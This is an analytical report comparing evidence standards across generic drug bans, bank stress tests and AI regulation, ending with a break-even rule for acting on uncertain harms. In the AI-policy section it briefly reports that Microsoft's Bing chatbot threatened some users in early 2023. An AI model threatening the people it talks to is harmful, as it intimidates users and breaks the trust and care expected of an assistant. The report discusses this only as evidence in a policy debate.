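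The United States temporarily banned the chemical relatives of fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid, as a class in February 2018, and China introduced its own class-wide ban in May 2019. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the American ban permanent. It covers substances that differ from fentanyl in one or more of five ways, such as having certain chemical groups added to a ring or having the ring replaced altogether. The Attorney General may publish a list of examples, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if it isn't on the list.

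Such a definition can cover more substances than anyone could test. If a chemist had ten options for each of the five kinds of change, and could also skip any of them, the definition would cover 11<sup>5</sup> − 1, or 161,050, substances. Lawmakers therefore have to assume that most of the family is dangerous because the known members are.

### Britain's ban on anything psychoactive

Britain went further in 2016 with its Psychoactive Substances Act, which bans the supply of any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it". A substance qualifies if it affects someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. This definition would cover coffee and wine, so Parliament exempted caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, along with drugs already controlled under the Misuse of Drugs Act. Possession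 is an offence only in prisons and other places of custody.

Even this definition has led to disputes over what it covers. Before the Act took effect, the government's scientific advisers concluded that "poppers", inhaled chemicals popular in nightclubs, fell outside it because they act on blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. Sellers of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, claimed the exemption for medicines. The Court of Appeal rejected this claim in 2017 because their canisters were not made for medical use.

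Even under a general definition, prosecutors need to know what a substance is. A forensic laboratory has to match the seized powder with a reference sample, and if nobody has tested that substance before, someone must show that it is psychoactive. A new drug is illegal to sell from its first day, but it may be some time before anyone can prove the offence in court.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) compared conditions before and after the ban. Its main survey covered people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales.

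| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new psychoactive substance in the past year | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, ages 16 to 24 | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| Used nitrous oxide in the past year | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| New psychoactive substances found by a Welsh testing service | 128 | 73 |
| Substances seen in the UK for the first time | 8 | 8 |

The fall in use from 0.7% to 0.4% means about 100,000 fewer users. Police identified 332 shops that had stopped selling these drugs, and prices rose. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use remained high among prisoners and homeless people, whom the survey largely missed. Deaths fell in England and Wales and rose in Scotland.

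The Home Office concluded that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), a response from a charity that campaigns for legal regulation of drugs, called the same results an "extensive failure". Both conclusions were defensible, because the Act largely met its aim of closing the shops but not its aim of ending the "cat and mouse" game in which new drugs replaced banned ones.

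The ban covered the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. The Home Office thought the Act had probably caused the fall in use, since overall drug use had not fallen and people didn't seem more reluctant to admit taking these drugs. That is reasonable, but other measures may have contributed. Police in Scotland had already closed most of the shops there, and officials in Belfast had done the same using consumer protection rules. In December 2016 the government also moved a large group of synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, to the older and harsher drugs law.

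### Fewer new drugs, but record quantities

Europe's Early Warning System, which collects reports of new drugs from national laboratories and police, has a longer record. The figures to 2017 come from the Home Office's review. Drug Policy Facts' *Growth in New/Novel Psychoactive Substances* quotes the EU drugs agency's figures for 2018 to 2023, and the 2025 figure comes from the agency's latest survey.

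| Year | New substances | Bans around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 48 | |
| 2012 | 74 | |
| 2013 | 81 | |
| 2014 | 101 | |
| 2015 | 98 | China bans 116 substances by name |
| 2016 | 66 | UK bans supply by effect |
| 2017 | 51 | |
| 2018–2022 | About 50 a year | US and China ban the fentanyl family, China bans synthetic cannabinoids |
| 2023 | 26 | |
| 2025 | 50 | China bans the nitazene family |

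EUDA attributes part of the decline to controls in Europe and in source countries, especially for new fentanyl relatives and synthetic cannabinoids. But the steepest fall over several years, from 98 to 51, came after China's list of 116 names and before the American and Chinese bans on the fentanyl family. A long list enforced where the drugs are made may therefore have done as much as any general definition. The agency could not explain the drop in 2023. Britain, which used to report many new drugs, also left the system after Brexit.

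The number of substances is a poor measure of harm, because a powder found once counts as much as a drug imported by the tonne. In 2024, EU countries reported a record 55 tonnes of new psychoactive substances, up from about 41 tonnes the year before, and five substances made up almost 90% of the 2024 total.

### Did the fentanyl bans cause the spread of nitazenes?

Isotonitazene, a nitazene, appeared in the same year as China's fentanyl ban, and nitazenes have since largely replaced fentanyl relatives among Europe's new opioids. *Old Drugs and New Challenges*, a 2023 medical review, suggests that as American authorities banned more fentanyl relatives, illegal chemists searched old research papers for other opioids. Those papers included instructions for making nitazenes, and no ban covered nitazenes as a family.

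European countries found 380 tablets containing nitazenes in 2022, 23,000 in 2023 and more than 50,000 in 2024. Reuters reported that nitazenes were linked to 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before.

The timing and the motive make it plausible that the bans helped push suppliers toward nitazenes, but suppliers might have turned to them anyway as a cheap and extremely strong alternative to heroin. Illegal nitazenes had killed ten people in Moscow in 1998, according to *Nitazenes*, two decades before the family bans. Fentanyl had also never been common in most of Europe, so many European users were not switching from fentanyl to nitazenes. The bans are more likely to have changed what laboratories chose to make than what users asked for.

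The same difficulty arises with the next replacement, the orphines. China banned nitazenes as a family in July 2025, and EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026) describes increased reports of orphines as "likely linked" to this. But all three orphines that countries formally reported as new in 2025 had been reported by 20 June, before the ban, and police had seized more than five kilograms of orphine powder in 2024. The ban cannot have caused those first appearances unless suppliers anticipated it, though it may well have sped up the spread of orphines. Five EU countries reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines between June 2024 and January 2026.

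### Useful molecules in a banned family

Drugs in the same chemical family can differ greatly. Some nitazenes are only about as strong as morphine, and at least one may be useful. *A µ-opioid receptor superagonist analgesic with minimal adverse effects* (Gomez, Ventriglia and colleagues, 2026) describes a nitazene called DFNZ that relieved pain in rats and mice. Opioids usually kill by slowing breathing, but DFNZ did not slow the animals' breathing, and it kept working after repeated doses. It may still fail in people, as many promising drugs do. But a ban broad enough to cover the nitazene family would probably include it.

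A ban does not necessarily stop such research, but it adds paperwork and delay. These matter more to a small laboratory than to a US government institute like the one where Gomez and many of the co-authors work. Britain's 2016 definition of synthetic cannabinoids covered so many compounds used in ordinary drug research that the government narrowed it in 2019.

The U.S. Congress tried to reduce the burden on researchers when it made the fentanyl ban permanent. Scientists who already hold a licence for tightly controlled drugs can start certain studies 30 days after giving notice, and others should get a decision within 45 days. These faster routes are open only if one of three federal departments runs or funds the work, or if the drug already has clearance for human trials. A company that funds its own search for a new painkiller therefore gets little help early on, when it has the most molecules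 to try.

The British ban, which defines drugs by their effect, seems to have caused less trouble for researchers. The Home Office found no evidence that it had harmed exempt activities, which include research and health care. But the ban applies to the sale of a substance "regardless of its potential for harm", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* A company that invented a safer alternative to alcohol could not sell it without a new exemption.

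Supporters of general definitions can reply that waiting to list each substance by name lets it hurt people first, and that most of the banned molecules have no lawful use, so banning a harmless one by mistake does little damage. They can also argue that switching to new substances is hard for suppliers, who have to find a new chemical family, learn to make it and win over customers. China's 2021 ban made the leading synthetic cannabinoids scarcer in Europe for a time, although some production has since moved to European laboratories.

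This argument is strong when the replacement is weaker or harder to make, but much less convincing for opioids. A drug 100 times as strong as heroin provides the same number of doses in a hundredth of the weight, so a supplier who has to hide shipments has good reason to choose it. If a family ban leads suppliers to replace a drug that doctors understand with a stronger one that laboratories can't yet detect, more people may die.

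### How suppliers respond to each wording

| Ban defined by | How suppliers get round it | What it may cover by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Change a few atoms | Very little |
| Similarity | Dispute the resemblance or deny that the drug is for people | Whatever a jury finds similar |
| Structure | Change a part that the definition fixes, or switch families | Inactive molecules and possible medicines |
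| Effect | Sell out of sight or claim an exemption | Harmless substances that alter mood |

A more precise ban is easier to obey but easier to get around. For example, most nitazenes have a single carbon atom linking two of their rings. In September 2025 Estonia reported one with two carbon atoms there, and a definition that required a single carbon would miss it. A limit on the computing power used to train an AI model has a similar weakness, because developers can measure how much they use and stay just below the limit.

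A ban by effect makes it much harder for chemists to design legal alternatives, because a drug without the banned effect would attract few buyers. Yet new drugs continued to appear in Britain after 2016. The Home Office gave two likely reasons. Chemists were still designing drugs to avoid the harsher Misuse of Drugs Act, and because the market is global, drugs designed to avoid another country's list can also reach Britain.

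Nitrous oxide remained easy to buy without any redesign because it had lawful uses in catering and medicine, and the ban on supplying it for pleasure had no visible effect on how many people used it. In November 2023 the British government added it by name to the older drugs law, which also made it a crime to possess the gas for pleasure.

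## Did loss records or stress tests reveal new financial risks?

Banks, like drug suppliers, change their behavior when the rules change. But bank losses are financial and usually recorded, so bank supervisors have far more past data than drug officials do. Supervisors also use stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a hypothetical crisis. Neither loss records nor stress tests gave much warning of the American housing crash that began in late 2006. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its ordinary financial reports showed the danger better than the official stress test did.

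### Value at risk and the calm years

In October 1987 share prices crashed around the world. By 1989 the chairman of JP Morgan wanted a report every afternoon on how much the bank could lose if the next day went fairly badly. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's then head of financial stability, traces the rise of value at risk to that period. Value at risk is the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, often one in a hundred.

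Banks often calculate value at risk by historical simulation. Suppose a bank holds £100 million of shares and bonds. An analyst takes the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days, about two years, and applies them to what the bank holds today. This gives 500 possible results for tomorrow, which she sorts from worst to best. One per cent of 500 is five, so the fifth-largest loss is the 99% value at risk. If the five largest losses are £3.4 million, £2.9 million, £2.6 million, £2.3 million and £2.1 million, the value at risk is £2.1 million. The bank can expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year.

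The calculation doesn't show how bad those two or three days could be. Suppose four crash days, each with a loss of £10 million, replace four ordinary days in the window. The fifth-largest loss is now £3.4 million, so value at risk has risen by only £1.3 million. If a fifth crash day then enters the window, value at risk jumps to £10 million. It falls again about two years later, when the crash days start to drop out.

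A window from calm years has no crash days. If a crash comes once every 25 years on average, a given two-year window has about an 8% chance of including the start of one. A 500-day window ending in mid-2007 began in mid-2005, when American house prices were still rising. A longer window would hardly have helped with housing, because the national fall that followed was the first of its size since house price indices began.

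Haldane calls the years from 1998 to 2007 a "Golden Decade" because they were unusually quiet. Over the long run, Britain's economic growth had varied about four times as much from year to year, and inflation seven times as much. To show how the quiet years affected risk measures, he calculated a kind of value at risk from the share prices of several large British banks, first with data up to July 2007 and then with the crisis included. The figures rose by almost 60% on average and more than doubled for some banks. These were his own illustrations, not the numbers the banks used to manage their trading.

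The banks' own risk estimates were also wrong. UBS, a Swiss bank, reported trading losses above its one-day 99% figure on 29 days in 2007, about ten times as many as expected. That August the finance director of Goldman Sachs said his bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much prices typically move. Haldane points out that if daily changes followed a bell curve, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should come only once in the age of the universe. The sensible conclusion was that the model was wrong. Historical simulation avoids the bell curve, but it can still understate risk if its data come from quiet years.

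The Basel Committee, which writes standards for bank regulators around the world, responded in July 2009 with *stressed value at risk*. Banks had to repeat the calculation with price changes from a year of severe losses, which for many portfolios meant 2007–2008, and hold capital against both results. If the stressed figure in the example above were £6 million, the two figures would total £8.1 million, nearly four times the ordinary £2.1 million. The stressed figure also doesn't shrink when markets calm down.

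This was an improvement, but the bad year still has to be one that happened. If a portfolio made money in 2008, the bank is supposed to look for a year in which the portfolio would have lost money, and the data may not contain one. The Committee has since adopted expected shortfall, which takes account of how bad the worst days are by averaging the losses beyond the cut-off, but it also relies on past price changes.

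### From scenario to capital shortfall

A stress test can include a crisis that has never happened. Supervisors choose a scenario, estimate what each bank would lose in it, and compare the loss with the bank's capital. Capital is the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything.

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of loans and £10 billion of capital, and must keep capital worth at least 4.5% of its loans. In the test's scenario, borrowers fail to repay £8 billion, while the bank earns £2 billion from its other business. Its capital falls to £4 billion, or 4% of its loans, so it has to raise another £500 million. Real tests give different weights to safe and risky assets and follow the bank quarter by quarter, but they also compare the bank's remaining capital with a minimum.

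The Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) is typical of the tests that the US central bank runs on large banks. In the severe scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, and share prices fall by 55%, house prices by 28.5% and commercial property prices by nearly 40%. The Federal Reserve (2022) estimated that the banks would together lose more than $600 billion and that their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.4% to 9.7%, still well above the minimum.

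### The test that calmed the markets in 2009

The usual example of a successful stress test is the one the US government announced in February 2009, during the worst months of the financial crisis. Barr (2023) recalls in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* that markets had lost confidence in banks that winter because nobody knew how much more the banks could lose. The test covered the 19 largest, each with more than $100 billion in assets. In May, supervisors published their estimate that the 19 could lose about $600 billion over two years, and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. By November, nine of the ten had raised enough. The tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, got more money from the Treasury.

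Some later evidence suggests that the test gave investors new information. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino studied how bank shares moved around the announcements. They found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks were short of capital, but learned from the results how large each gap was.

The test's contribution to the recovery is harder to measure. Any bank that couldn't raise the money privately could get it from the Treasury, so a bad result did not mean collapse. Michael Barr, who worked at the Treasury at the time and later ran bank supervision at the Fed, says in *Preserving the dynamism and credibility of stress testing* (2025) that this backstop "played a big role" in the test's success. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010, and only seven failed. The large Irish banks passed, but by November Ireland needed an international rescue,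 mainly because of its banks. A published test does little to restore trust if investors think the scenario is too mild or if no money is available for the banks that fail.

The American scenario was not especially harsh either. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% in the worse of the two official scenarios, although it stayed below that scenario's figure the following year. The test also began more than a year after the crisis did, when the danger was already well known. It is therefore good evidence that stress tests can estimate losses from a known risk, but very little evidence that they can reveal a new one.

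### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier American stress test was meant to find trouble in advance at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee repayment to investors. By June 2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. In 1992 Congress had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and ordered it to set capital requirements with a stress test. OFHEO spent almost a decade on the rule, which took effect in 2002. That year Fannie Mae published a paper in which the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that companies meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

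Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters to June 2008. Fannie Mae later had to correct its accounts, and on the corrected figures it only just met the standard in 2003. The government took control of both companies on 6 September 2008 and eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

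The test was forward-looking, but it relied on old records. Staff had estimated the chance of default from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated those estimates while the rule was in force. Lending had changed in the meantime. In the older data, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as people who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008, newer data put the ratio at 16. The old model predicted that about 0.5% of the companies' standard 30-year loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008.

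The stress test scenario copied a regional slump. The law required the regulator to find the worst losses on loans from any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the population. The regulator chose loans made in 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, and used house prices from that part of the country for the ten years of the test. House prices in the scenario fell by 11% from their peak, compared with 18% nationally after 2006. The scenario's prices also rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans become increasingly likely to default.

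Frame and colleagues reran the test on the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of their business, to see which changes would have given an earlier warning. They looked for the date when the required capital first exceeded the legal minimum of 0.45%.

| Default model | House prices in the scenario | First warning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Official scenario | July–September 2008 |
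| Original | Actual fall after 2006 | October–December 2007 |
| Updated every quarter | Official scenario | October–December 2007 |
| Updated, with credit scores, local unemployment and other data | Actual fall after 2006 | Second half of 2006 |

Keeping the model up to date would alone have produced the warning about nine months earlier. The last row is less realistic, because no regulator in 2006 could have known how far prices would fall. Frame and colleagues say that a scenario milder than the real crash doesn't prove the test was badly designed, since holding enough capital for every conceivable disaster might cost more than it is worth.

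Even the best version of the test would have shown no problem for 2005. It covered only the mortgages the companies already had, and more than half of those that defaulted in 2008 had been made in 2006 and 2007. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had advised against including future loans because guesses about them were "inherently speculative". Such guesses were speculative, but leaving out future loans amounted to assuming they wouldn't matter.

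The regulator did not update the model, partly because the law required a rule detailed enough for anyone with the data to apply. It therefore published every equation and could hardly change one without a public rule-making process. Because the test stayed the same, the companies could plan around it, and Frame and colleagues think it became a compliance exercise. The regulator was also weak because it depended on Congress for its budget every year, while the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Disclosure became an issue again in October 2025, when the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models behind its bank stress tests for public comment. Publication would let outsiders find mistakes but could also make the models harder to change.

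### Why banks tested themselves against mild scenarios

Banks also ran their own stress tests before the crisis. A few years before it, the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator invited them to seminars and asked which scenarios they used. Haldane recalls that the scenarios were "very modest". The officials wondered whether the banks had forgotten past disasters or couldn't model how one bank's failure would spread to others.

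One banker gave a simpler explanation. Bank staff had no reason to show managers a severe scenario, because in a crisis that bad the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the government would have to rescue the bank. Haldane says the other bankers stared at their shoes. The officials were shocked, but governments did then rescue the banks.

This is one person's account of one meeting, though later events support it. When the authorities asked banks to run a scenario like the crisis then under way, some said it would take months. Haldane concluded that the banks had been using stress tests to satisfy regulators rather than to manage risk.

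Official guidance could also produce mild scenarios. British rules required banks to consider a one-in-25-year shock. In the 25 years before 2007, the economy's largest annual fall was 1.4%. In records going back to 1857, the average one-in-25-year fall was 3.8%. A bank that applied the rule using only recent data would therefore have prepared for a recession less than half as deep as the longer record suggested.

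Haldane proposed that the authorities set common scenarios and that banks also run *reverse stress tests*, in which a bank starts from its own failure and works backwards to find what could cause it. A company building a threat model similarly starts from a feared outcome. Reverse tests make it harder to choose a comfortable scenario, but the people running them still have to imagine the right route to failure.

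### Silicon Valley Bank and falling interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology companies and held their cash. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. A bond with a fixed payment loses value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. The Fed raised rates quickly during 2022, and the bank's bonds lost value. Its customers were short of new investment and began to withdraw their cash.

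In the official scenario for 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and the yield on ten-year government bonds fell from about 1.5% to 0.75%, but by early March 2023 the actual yield had risen to about 4%. A new ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year would gain roughly 7% in value if yields fell to 0.75%, as in the scenario, and lose about 20% if they rose to 4%.

Interest rates did rise gently in the 2022 test's baseline, a forecast-like scenario that did not determine how much capital banks needed. They also rose in a separate market shock, which applied only to banks with large trading businesses. CU Times (2023) reported that the main recession scenarios had included rising rates only in 2013 and 2015. The Fed reduced the number of scenarios after Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature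 Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

Fortune (2023) reported that Fed chair Jerome Powell attributed the oversight to "the natural human tendency to fight the last war". In 2008 banks had lost money because borrowers didn't repay, and interest rates had fallen in the recession that followed. The designers of the test had prepared for that to happen again.

Silicon Valley Bank was not in the test. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the rules, the bank would have had its first official stress test in 2024, because banks got a long transition period after passing $100 billion in assets. Under the rules before 2019, it would have had its first test in 2020.

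An earlier test would probably not have caught the problem. Mises Wire, published by a free-market institute, argues that the bank would very likely have passed the 2022 test, because its capital ratio at the end of 2021 was 14.9%, compared with 14.1% for the banks that took the test. A fall in rates would have raised the value of its bonds. The old rules also required banks to test themselves against their own scenarios, but nobody can know whether this bank would have included a rise in rates.

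Another of the old rules required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The Fed estimated that Silicon Valley Bank would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. Having to fix the shortfall might have changed how the bank behaved. But on 9 March customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. No rule based on earlier runs like that one would have covered withdrawals on the scale of Silicon Valley Bank's.

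### The warnings that nobody acted on

Some Fed staff saw the danger before Silicon Valley Bank failed. In June 2022 they wrote a special report on banks with large losses on bonds they hadn't yet sold, and Silicon Valley Bank was the largest bank near the top of the list. On 14 February 2023, less than a month before the failure, staff briefed the Fed's governors on the effect of rising rates, using the bank as an example. In its review, the Fed found that its analysts had identified the main risks, apart from such a fast run, but it couldn't tell whether their work had changed how anyone supervised the bank. Only a year or so earlier, an internal list of top risks had focused on low interest rates.

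The bank's own tests had also detected the risk. From July 2022, when it first had to run liquidity stress tests under the stricter rules for large banks, it repeatedly failed them. Managers arranged only some of the extra funding it needed and switched to less cautious assumptions, which hid part of the shortfall. In April 2022, when the bank exceeded its limit for interest-rate risk, they had similarly changed the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their money in the bank.

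Supervisors were slow to respond. According to the Federal Reserve's summary of the review, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Supervisors spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

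Kupiec (2023), an economist who testified to the US Senate, argued that nobody needed a stress test to see the danger. The bank's ordinary reports to regulators showed that by early March its assets were probably worth less than it owed. His argument is strong because at the end of 2022 the bank had core capital of $13.7 billion and about $17.7 billion of losses on bonds it still held. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its capital, mostly because it said it would keep the bonds until they matured.

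In the terms used for AI harms, people had named this danger but not prevented it. The recorded losses were more useful than the official scenario because they were current. A record of bank failures up to 2021 would have directed attention to bad loans, as the scenario did.

The Fed has since widened its tests. In 2023 it tested the eight largest banks against an exploratory shock of rising rates and high inflation, according to Quartz. It had announced this test a month before Silicon Valley Bank failed, so some officials already thought the main scenario was too narrow. That October, Barr argued for using several scenarios because "a single scenario cannot cover the range of plausible risks", Banking Dive reported. The Fed's inspector general recommended that supervisors of large banks assess both forward-looking risks and financial indicators (*Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank*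 (2023)).

### A rule that combined loss records with scenarios

Regulators had already tried to combine the two kinds of evidence in a formal calculation. In 1995 the trader Nick Leeson hid losses that destroyed Barings, one of Britain's oldest banks. This was an *operational* loss, one caused by failures of people, systems or procedures, or by outside events such as a fire. Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, required banks to hold capital against such losses. Under its advanced measurement approach, large banks could calculate that capital with their own models if their supervisors agreed.

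A bank's model had to draw on four kinds of evidence:

- its own losses over at least five years, or three when it first adopted the method
- losses at other banks, from shared databases or public reports
- scenarios, in which experienced staff estimated how often a severe event might happen and what it would cost
- indicators of its current business and controls, such as staff turnover or overdue repairs to its systems

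Most banks combined the evidence by simulation. For each kind of loss, such as fraud by outsiders, an analyst estimated how many cases to expect each year and how their costs would vary. A computer then simulated perhaps 100,000 years of losses and ranked the years by total loss. The bank needed enough capital to cover all but the worst one year in a thousand, here the 100th-largest total.

No bank had close to a thousand years of data. By the 3/*n* rule, a bank that had gone ten years without a disaster could still have a yearly chance of one as high as about 30%. Banks pooled their records to get more data. A hundred banks with ten years of data each have 1,000 bank-years in total, but on average those would include only one loss of the relevant size, and that loss might reflect weak controls at a single bank.

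The result therefore depended heavily on judgement. Suppose a bank's experts estimate that a rogue trader will lose £1 billion once in 500 years. The chance of that loss is then above one in a thousand a year, and the bank must hold at least £1 billion. If they estimate once in 2,000 years, the chance is below that threshold, and the requirement could drop by hundreds of millions of pounds. Nobody could tell from the records which estimate was right, and the bank saved money if its supervisor accepted that the loss was rarer.

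In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the method. It said the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied so widely that nobody could compare the results. The replacement, finalized in December 2017, is a formula that every bank calculates in the same way. It starts with the bank's income and other measures of the size of its business. A bank that scores €2 billion on this scale has a basic requirement of 12% of the first billion and 15% of the second, or €270 million.

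The formula then adjusts this amount for the bank's losses over the previous ten years. The loss figure is 15 times the yearly average, and the multiplier is

ln(*e* − 1 + (loss figure ÷ basic requirement)<sup>0.8</sup>)

If the loss figure equals the basic requirement, the multiplier is 1. A bank that lost €36 million a year has a loss figure of €540 million, twice its basic requirement. Its multiplier is 1.24, so it needs about €335 million. If it lost €9 million a year, it would need about €224 million.

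The new formula left out scenarios and control indicators, and countries are allowed to leave out past losses too. The European Union and Britain both fixed the multiplier at 1, so a bank there has the same requirement whether it has lost €9 million a year or €36 million. This makes banks easier to compare but ignores useful evidence. Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis, two Federal Reserve economists, found in 2016 that American banks' past operational losses helped to predict their exposure to large future losses, and that the frequency of past losses was especially useful.

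Scenarios and loss records might work together despite the method's failure. Regulators had let each bank decide how to weigh them, though the bank gained from a low estimate and the supervisor had little chance of proving it wrong. The four kinds of evidence could still help a bank find its weak points, even if they couldn't support a precise estimate of a one-in-a-thousand-year loss.

### What bank supervisors have and AI regulators lack

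Finance has much longer records than AI. Haldane could show that the decade before the crisis was unusual because he had British share prices going back to 1693, including the collapse of the South Sea Bubble in 1720. AI incident databases cover only a few years of heavy use, and the models change within months.

Bank losses are also measured in a common unit, money, so a supervisor can add losses on mortgages to losses on company loans and compare the total with a bank's capital. AI harms such as a wrongful rejection by a CV filter, a fake nude image and a death can't be added together until someone decides how much each one matters. Money is an incomplete measure, since the sum a bank loses on a repossessed house doesn't measure what the family lost, but it lets supervisors compare banks.

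Supervisors can also inspect a bank directly. By 2021 the Fed had a team of about 20 people on Silicon Valley Bank, and from January 2022 the bank sent the Fed detailed liquidity data every month. The team could demand changes and lower the bank's ratings. By contrast, AI developers run most of the important tests on their own models and decide how much of the results to publish.

Perhaps the biggest advantage is that capital absorbs losses whatever their cause. A bank that raises capital because of a stress test on house prices is also somewhat safer if a trader commits fraud or interest rates rise. Safeguards for AI are usually much more specific. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons won't help a teenager in despair, so an AI developer that prepares for the wrong danger may get very little protection.

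## How much evidence should be needed before a category is added?

A duty aimed at the wrong danger costs money and protects hardly anybody, but people may get hurt if legislators wait until they are certain. Some researchers and politicians want evidence of harm before a government imposes costly duties, while others argue that demanding proof causes delay and favours the companies that hold the evidence. They disagree much less about cheap rules meant only to gather information.

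### Why some people want evidence first

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other AI researchers argued that the risks behind any "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) collected this and similar statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and argued against them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted lawmakers to wait until they understood the *marginal risk* of AI, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. By this measure, a chatbot that repeats instructions from a library book adds very little risk, because a criminal could borrow the book.

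The same argument helped defeat SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safeguards and audits for the most advanced models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed it because they saw little scientific evidence that such models could cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote in his veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

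Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are meaningless because there is no past data to check them against. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and expect it to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to notice and correct problems. They prefer defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as better email filters against phishing. They also warn that if governments restrict who may build powerful models, a few companies will control them, and a fault in one model could then affect almost everyone.

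Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for general defences resembles an older argument by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he compared *anticipation*, preventing predicted dangers, with *resilience*, the ability to cope with dangers that nobody predicted. Bank capital, for example, provides resilience. Wildavsky usually favoured resilience, because money spent on preventing the wrong danger is not available when a different one occurs. He accepted anticipation where people could confidently predict a danger and knew how to prevent it.

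Martin Ebers, a law professor, made a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act in a 2024 article, *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that legislators had relied on little empirical evidence, had not properly weighed benefits against risks, and had fixed the high-risk uses in closed lists. His last point can support more regulation as well as less. A closed list may burden a fairly harmless system in a listed area, but it also leaves out companion chatbots, which have been linked to several deaths.

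### Why others think proof comes too late

Casper and his co-authors value evidence, but they think the existing evidence is too biased to justify waiting for more. Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice remains in the words the model associates with different people.

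Companies may also have a reason not to look for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about putting problems in writing, because an opponent can use the documents in court. If a regulator can act only on documented harm, a company can lower its risk of being regulated by documenting less.

They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more research. S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues print three statements without naming the speakers and invite readers to guess which ones concern AI. The statements, which are hard to tell apart, come from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the 2024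 letter by Lofgren and others.

This history shows that industries have abused calls for evidence, but someone with good reasons to oppose a false alarm would also ask for evidence. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement had company ties that it did not disclose. A later note mentioned unlisted affiliations without naming them. These undisclosed ties are a good reason to read the statement carefully, though its argument could still be right.

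David Collingridge described a more general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but don't know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, a city can plan for fewer cars before it builds its suburbs, but by the time the traffic is unbearable, thousands of people already live miles from their work. People often use this "control dilemma" to justify early rules, but Collingridge trusted forecasts about as little as Wildavsky did. He advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct later.

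The latest International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February 2026, calls much the same problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The experts do not recommend either approach over the other.

### The break-even probability

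A simple rule makes the choice more concrete. A government should act if

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share the rule prevents > cost of the rule

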